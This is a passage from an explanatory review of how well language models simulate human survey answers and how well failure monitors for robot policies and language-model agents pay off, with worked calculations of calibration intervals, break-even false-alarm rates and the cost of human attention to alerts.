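The differences add up to 24 points, so the distance is 0.12, meaning 12 of every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the human ones. Even a perfect simulator would be about 0.02 away from a sample of 1,000 people, and about 0.07 away from a sample of 100, because who takes part varies by chance.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 20 datasets from surveys, psychological tests and decision experiments. Its score compares the model's distance from the human answers with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share. A perfect match scores 100 and the equal guess scores 0. In the example, the model is 0.12 away from the human answers and the equal guess is 0.20 away, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.12/0.20) = 40. (The benchmark divides by the equal guess's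 average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly.) The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

Scores varied widely by type of question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion questions, −19.2 on ratings of jokes and −38.2 on a set of moral dilemmas. On questions where demographic groups disagree, the leading models did worse when answering for one group instead of the whole population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, but only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender.

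Newer models do better, though their errors remain uneven. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's squared error with that of a small poll. In the example, the squared differences add up to 0.0184. A poll of r people would have an expected squared error of 0.70/r, so the model is as accurate as a poll of 0.70/0.0184, or about 38, people. The best of the sixteen models tested was as accurate as a poll of 23 people on 961 older questions, and of 49 people on 250 questions from polls taken after its training. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On the older questions, the tenth with the largest errors accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

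### Digital twins

Some researchers try to imitate individuals instead of populations. A digital twin is a model that receives a long record of one person's answers and predicts their answers to new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes with the same people.

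Accuracy was one minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, models given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the models given only demographic facts. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers varied too little from one twin to another.

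Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce the average effects in an experiment while giving little information about which people differ from the average. This can happen because averages and distributions don't depend on who gave which answer. Shuffling a perfect set of predictions among the respondents would leave the distribution unchanged, but the predictions would no longer contain information about any individual.

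### Models that describe variation but do not produce it

Many simulations describe a person, have the model answer as that person, and repeat this with many descriptions, without ever asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this procedure on 100 questions from Pew, an American polling organization. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 people, whose descriptions gave their race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance from the human answers was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for the percentages, once per question, the distance was 0.22.

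GPT-4o's answers varied too little when the same question was repeated for the same person. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of the combinations GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The answers should have varied more because the six demographic facts describing each person also fit thousands of others who would disagree with one another, although a single real person might repeat an answer.

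The same thing happened when the instructions stated the right distribution. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, though it gave the percentages correctly when asked to describe them. On some of these tests, the leading option was more than a million times as probable as the next. Getting a 70–30 split from such a gap would require raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, to about 17, but the maximum is 2.

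Training that teaches models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage of training, the average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. They argue that text prediction rewards a model for covering everything people might write, while the later training rewards it for concentrating on one preferred answer. According to *Beyond Averages* (2026), having a model reason explicitly before answering also narrows the distribution of its answers.

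The spread of a model's repeated answers is a poor alarm for departures from human behavior. Suppose 98% of people agree with one statement and 52% agree with another, and the model answers "agree" 50 times out of 50 to both. The spread is zero both times, but the distance between the model's answers and people's is 0.02 for the first statement and 0.48 for the second. Low spread therefore doesn't mean that people agree or that the model is right. Jang and colleagues increased the spread by varying the wording and the order of the options, which reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36. But the amount of spread then depends partly on how the engineer varies the prompt.

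The percentages a model describes are more accurate, but their spread doesn't show whether the model has left human behavior either. An even split may reflect a divided public (aleatoric uncertainty) or the model's lack of information about the question (epistemic uncertainty). Robot policies trained only on demonstrations may be less prone to narrow sampling, because they don't go through the later training that language models do.

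### How many simulated answers to count

A researcher can generate a million simulated answers for very little money, and ordinary statistics would then give a tiny margin of error. That margin covers only chance variation in the model's answers, not the gap between the model and people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, correct for this by limiting how many simulated answers count. They extended the method in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*

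For a yes-or-no question, one method uses the confidence interval ȳ ± z·s·√(C/k), where ȳ is the average of the simulated answers, s is their standard deviation, k is the number of simulated answers counted, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and C is a constant above 1 that widens the interval. Suppose 40% of people would say yes, 60% of simulated answers are yes, and C is 2. With 10 answers, the interval is about 60% ± 43 points, which includes the true value but is too wide to be useful. With 46 answers, it is ± 20 points, which just reaches 40%. With 1,000 answers, it is ± 4 points, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

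To choose k, the researchers use a calibration set of similar questions that people have already answered. For each possible k, they calculate the share of questions whose human average falls outside the interval. They then pick the largest k for which this share is at most half the error rate they will tolerate, both at that k and at every smaller one. They halve the rate because the human averages are estimates. When an interval misses the true average, sampling error can still put the observed average inside the interval and hide the miss, but this should happen no more than about half the time.

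With m calibration questions and a tolerated error rate α, the interval for a new question contains the true average with probability at least about 1 − α − √(2/m). For α = 5% and 231 calibration questions, that is 86%. In tests on real surveys, measured error rates were close to or below the target. Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one holds on average over new cases that resemble the calibration set.

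Dividing the chosen k by C gives an estimate of how many people the model is worth. On opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people. At predicting students' performance on school mathematics questions, none of the eight models was worth much more than 20. Bang and colleagues define worth differently, and their figure is roughly twice what a formula based on Huang and colleagues' approach gives for the same predictions.

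A low count is a useful warning about a class of questions, but it doesn't show which questions the model will get badly wrong. Suppose a researcher has 100 calibration questions on which people split nearly evenly, and wants 95% intervals with C = 2. The model is 30 points off on 10 questions and 3 points off on the rest. Only about 10 simulated answers can then count, so every question gets an interval of roughly ±44 points, including the 90 on which the model is nearly right.

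If the model is 30 points off on only one of the 100 questions, the method can count about 100 answers, and the intervals shrink to ±14 points. The interval for the bad question almost certainly excludes the true value, but the method still meets its target. Nothing distinguishes that question from the other 99 until people answer it.

### Predicting which question will fail

If a monitor could identify the tenth of questions with the largest errors in Bang and colleagues' older surveys, and researchers polled enough people on those questions alone, the best model's squared error would fall by about half. Its estimates would then be about as accurate as a poll of 46 people instead of 23.

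Checking for disagreement between models would miss most of these errors. When Bang and colleagues' best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The two models' answers were also much closer to each other than to the human answers. Combining all sixteen models only increased the number of human respondents they were equivalent to from 23 to 25.

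*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) comes closest to a question-by-question forecast. It starts from a method that corrects simulated answers with a small human sample. Suppose a model's answers average 0.60 over a large simulated population. For 100 people who also took the survey, the model's predictions average 0.58, but the real answers average 0.41. The model is 0.17 too high for these people, so the method lowers the 0.60 estimate to 0.43.

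Rectification difficulty is the variation that remains after the best such correction, and it determines how many people the survey needs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past surveys to predict it from a question's wording and answer options. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.73 for a set of behavioral-economics questions and 0.48 for a political survey. They used the predictions to decide how many people to ask each question, then corrected the simulated answers. This reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, respectively, compared with an ordinary survey of the same size.

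A low predicted difficulty is no reason to trust uncorrected answers, because difficulty does not measure the gap between model and people. If a model rates everything exactly one point too high, the gap is large but the difficulty is zero, because the correction removes the whole error. Conversely, a model that predicts the correct average for every person has no gap in the average, but the difficulty stays as high as it would be without a model.

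In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a regression on 68 questions showed that features of the questions explained 61% of the variation in how far models' answers were from people's. But this measures how well the regression fits those questions, not how well it would predict the gap on new ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sorts uses of simulated consumers into "Trust", "Correct" and "Walk Away", but it relies on human evidence about the target question. There seems to be no well-tested method for predicting, before anyone has answered, which questions a model will get badly wrong.

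Without such a method, it is safer to ask some people every question. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, Bang and colleagues found that asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with the best model's was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to surveying 72.

### Validation and the case for simulation

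In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe heuristic validation, one of two ways of justifying simulated data. Researchers show that a model's responses match people's in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a questionnaire or choosing which hypothesis to test. They argue that it can't support a confirmatory study, because a match in one setting does not rule out systematic errors in another. In one comparison they cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

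For confirmatory research they prefer statistical calibration, which uses human answers to correct simulated ones, as in the example above. Under explicit assumptions, such as a human sample that represents the target population, the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, though a poor model saves less money. With a large simulated sample, the best correction reduces the number of people needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. The digital twins' average correlation of 0.20 would reduce that number by 4%.

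Huang and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches. It offers a statistical guarantee, but that guarantee is based on human answers to other questions, so someone still has to judge whether the new question is similar enough to them.

Proponents of simulation think better methods can fix much of this. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify five problems, including too little diversity and poor generalization to new settings, all of which they consider tractable. They point out that most studies have used few of the available techniques, such as adding interview transcripts to the prompt or fine-tuning on social-science data. Their strongest example is a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Such effects are differences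 between groups, so errors common to both groups cancel, as they largely did between countries in *Wrong Together*. Anthis, Liu and colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies now, which is close to Hullman and colleagues' position, and expect wider use soon.

Bang and colleagues' results give this optimism some support, especially where a model can build on real data. When their best model predicted a demographic or political group's answers without any human data, its predictions were as good as polling 27 members of that group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were as good as polling 163. Most of the gain came from cancelling errors the model made about both the group and the population, so it depends on already having a poll of the population.

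## RESCUE: whether acting on an alarm helps

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on a monitor's alarms leaves a robot's operator better off than ignoring them. The operator may not have a remedy like that of a pollster, who can ask people instead after learning that a model is wrong about a question. The alarm may come after the robot has dropped a block out of reach, or may interrupt a run that was about to succeed.

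### Restarting from saved moments

The researchers used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA), on simulated household tasks. Every 8 or 10 steps, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy, so they could return to any saved moment and try a different response.

One response to an alarm is to let the policy continue. Another is a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and releases what it is holding, and backs away before the policy resumes. The third is to stop, reset the scene and start a new attempt. The researchers calculated the cost of the third response instead of simulating it.

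A branch is a restart from a saved moment. Small random disturbances to the arm's movements make the branches differ. The study covered 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches. As a check, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved moments under the original conditions, and every replay reproduced the recorded movements exactly.

### The recoverability horizon

The recoverability horizon of a failed run is the last saved moment at which some available response still has at least a 50% chance of success in the time left. In one failed run, step 48 met this standard and step 56 did not. Every run had a limit of 220 steps.

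The method starts with four branches per moment and response, and adds more, up to 16, where the result is close to the 50% limit. A few lucky branches could make a hopeless moment look recoverable, so the method uses a deliberately low estimate of the success rate. If k of n branches succeed, the estimate is the 25th percentile of a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution, which describes the plausible success rates given that result. Three successes in four branches give an estimate of 0.58, which is enough for the moment to count as recoverable, but two successes give only 0.35. With 16 branches, at least ten must succeed.

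The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable moment. For the last two rows, the researchers deliberately weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements.

| Policy and setting | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
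| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by at least one of the two responses. For the other 32, neither response would have had a good chance of completing the attempt, whichever saved moment the alarm came at. The script also moved the horizon later, by a median of 40 steps among the 13 failures that had a horizon under both responses.

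The figure of 14 is low partly because the researchers selected only runs that had failed when the policy continued. Continuing could therefore succeed only if the random disturbances changed the outcome. In the 61 failures that could be replayed without disturbances, continuing never succeeded, while the script could still recover from at least one moment in 31 of them.

The script made outcomes worse in the two noisy settings, probably because the policy could often recover from a random disturbance by itself, while the script used up 20 or 30 of the remaining steps. Whether the robot can recover therefore depends on the response to the alarm as well as on the robot's state.

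Alarms often came too late. If the policy simply continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a horizon. But this is weak evidence against the monitors, since an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Interrupting a run may not be worthwhile even if the run is recoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare stopping with never intervening by expressing every penalty in resets. They set the penalty for time so that a successful run of median length counts as 0.1 resets.

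A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time the robot would have spent failing. A false alarm costs a reset that nobody needed, plus a new attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate, f*, is the rate at which the savings and the costs are equal:

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c × (T − t) / (Δ + C)

The table explains each term and gives values for OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes. The monitor here measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimeter between checks.

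| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures that the monitor flags | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 |
| t | Average step at which the monitor flags a failure | 133 |
| Δ | One reset, minus the time saved by cutting a successful run short | 1 − 0.00103 × (116 − 61.9) = 0.944 |
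| C | Expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.297 |

In 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and the monitor flags 121 of them. Each correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so together they save about 10.8 resets. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets. The savings therefore offset 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.01%.

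The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which used 78 resets. Per completed task, using the monitor took 0.0835 more resets than never intervening, an increase of 28%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even an ideal detector, which flags every failure at the first step, would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. The ranges reflect uncertainty about when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted. FIPER's strictest thresholds flagged 13% of successful runs, though on different tasks.

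### Verdicts on real monitors

The study compared the progress monitor with one that measures how jerky the commands are, one that measures disagreement among sampled actions, and two versions of SAFE-style probes of the policy's activations. Not every monitor applied to every setting, which left 15 combinations of monitor and setting.

The researchers judged each of the 15 combinations by five conventional criteria: three versions of AUROC, one that gave credit for early detection, and one that checked whether alarms came before the recoverability horizon. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts. None of the 15 combinations passed when the criterion was a lower cost than never intervening. The criteria are related and the data overlap, so the 75 verdicts are not independent tests.

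Run length inflated the detection scores, as it had in FIPER's tests. All 262 failures lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted the steps in a run separated failures from successes perfectly. The progress monitor's AUROC with OpenVLA-OFT fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the evaluation used only the early part of each run.

The monitors lost money for different reasons. The progress monitor raised its alarms late. One version of the SAFE-style probe ranked failures well but flagged 26.5% of successful runs at a threshold meant to flag 5%. The disagreement monitor for π0.5 had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but using it appeared to cost slightly more than never intervening.

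Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset, with the same monitors, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But no monitor clearly reduced the cost in the two settings with altered scenes. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms.

Some monitors did help in other tests. With the weakened policy, intervening on the SAFE-style probe's alarms did better than never intervening in three of six tests, and the gain was largest where 34% of runs failed. In *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from mistakes, adding a monitor raised the success rates of both interventions tested, to 77.0% and 75.5%.

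### When a failure does damage

These verdicts depend on failures doing little harm. The simulated robots kept trying until time ran out, and failure led only to lost time and a reset. A real robot can break things or injure someone. An imitator's departures from human behavior matter most when nobody can undo the result, and the study contains no such case. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the penalties themselves and that real hardware may add damage and delays.

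The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose each failure also does damage worth 100 resets, and stopping at the alarm always prevents it. Each flagged failure then saves 100.09 resets instead of 0.09. The expected cost of a fresh start, C, rises from 0.3 to 16.2, because a new attempt may also end in damage. With the other values unchanged, the break-even rate is

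f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 100.09 / (0.944 + 16.2) = 0.82.

The operator could now tolerate false alarms on 82% of successful runs instead of 1%, so the same monitor that was a net loss would be well worth using. At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor would be worth using even if the damage per failure were much smaller, equivalent to as little as about 0.6 resets.

This assumes that the alarm comes before the damage. If it always came afterwards, the break-even rate would fall to 0.07%, lower than with no damage, because each unnecessary restart would create another chance of an accident. But if the damage were equivalent to 100 resets, the monitor would be worth using even if it prevented the damage in only about 8% of failures.

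Rarer failures also lower the break-even rate. If only one run in 1,000 failed, it would be about 7.7% with timely alarms, just above the monitor's actual rate.

### Prediction and prevention in language-model agents

An alarm can also do harm by changing what happens next. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. They ran three agents on the same tasks with and without the critic.

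The intervention did not improve any agent's success rate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Even the best of its four versions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's rate from 64.0% to 38.5% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 54.7%, and left GLM-4.7's at 70.3%. The intervention helped most on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where it raised Qwen's rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

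Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by counting recoveries and disruptions. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate is higher than disruption/(recovery + disruption).

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68). The agent failed 89% of the time, so the expected change was 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If it had failed only half the time, the same rates would have produced a loss of 22 points. The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the full result, but the researchers tested its prediction only on the kind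 of task used in the pilot.

In many disruptions, the agent started with a correct answer. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. The agent then began a search, which triggered more interruptions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

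Better prediction would not have helped much. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted at its usual threshold, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained the three agents between 4.0 and 7.7 points.

A predictor may also have a high AUROC but detect little about the run in progress. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined seven language models that each tried to fix the same 500 software issues. A score based only on how many other models had failed at an issue reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that used data from the run reached only about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable after controlling for the issue's difficulty and the model's ability. Alarms from such predictors mostly pick out hard issues and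 weak models, so retrying with the same model is unlikely to help.

Stopping a run can still save computation. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Shi and Assunção report that restarting unpromising runs reduced the amount of text that coding agents processed by 14.6–20.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but raised the success rate by only 0.2 points.

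One remedy is to train the monitor on what an intervention would achieve. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, restarted ALFWorld runs from saved moments, much as RESCUE does, and compared continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of moments and quitting in 48%, so the predicted risk alone was not enough to decide what to do.

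A controller trained on these outcomes was then tested on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the helper. It handed over to the helper in 35% of runs, and 45% of runs succeeded. A system that acted on predicted failure handed over in 48% of runs, and 37% succeeded. The controller's advantage was small in two tests of question answering and arithmetic.

### The cost of human attention

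RESCUE's formula has no separate term for a person's attention. In the worked example, a correct alarm saves only 0.09 resets. If answering it takes attention worth more than that, the monitor is a net loss even without false alarms.

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) define a supervisor's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of times the person has to take over, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the average number of actions per takeover. They asked ten people to play a memory card game while supervising three simulated robots.

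With ThriftyDAgger, people intervened 7.9 times on average, for about 23 actions each time. With SafeDAgger, an older method, they intervened 22.1 times, for about 11 actions each time. If switching took no time, the total burden on people would be 179 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 234 with SafeDAgger. If each switch took as long as 20 actions, the totals would be 337 and 676.

The robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, and the participants found 33 and 18 matching pairs of cards, respectively. The methods also differ in when the robot requests help and when it takes back control, so the number of requests may not explain the whole difference.

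A test with a real robot gave similar results. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors and, at the same time, check its labels for objects in photographs. One alert system went off whenever the robot got stuck or made no progress for a set time. The other had learned from simulated missions to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work.

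| Average per ten-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found supervising the robot hardest with no alerts, because they had to keep watching it. Some requests for help therefore reduce a supervisor's burden. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators may respond differently.

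The timing of requests for help matters too. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a hospital. People have to load the robots and receive what they deliver. A dispatch rule designed to minimize lateness started 46% of robot missions when no porter was free. Sending robots only when staff were free halved the calls for help and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used the robots less. Deliveries by people alone were still the least late on average.

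Medicine offers more evidence on how people respond to frequent alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 1.3 million reminders that software showed to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the number of reminders and their repetition seem to matter more than how long a reminder has been in use. These are correlations, and clinicians who see many reminders may differ in other ways.

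Hospital monitors that track patients' vital signs have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a literature review, found 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alerts, including ones that could have signaled a patient getting worse. Some staff turned the alarms off.
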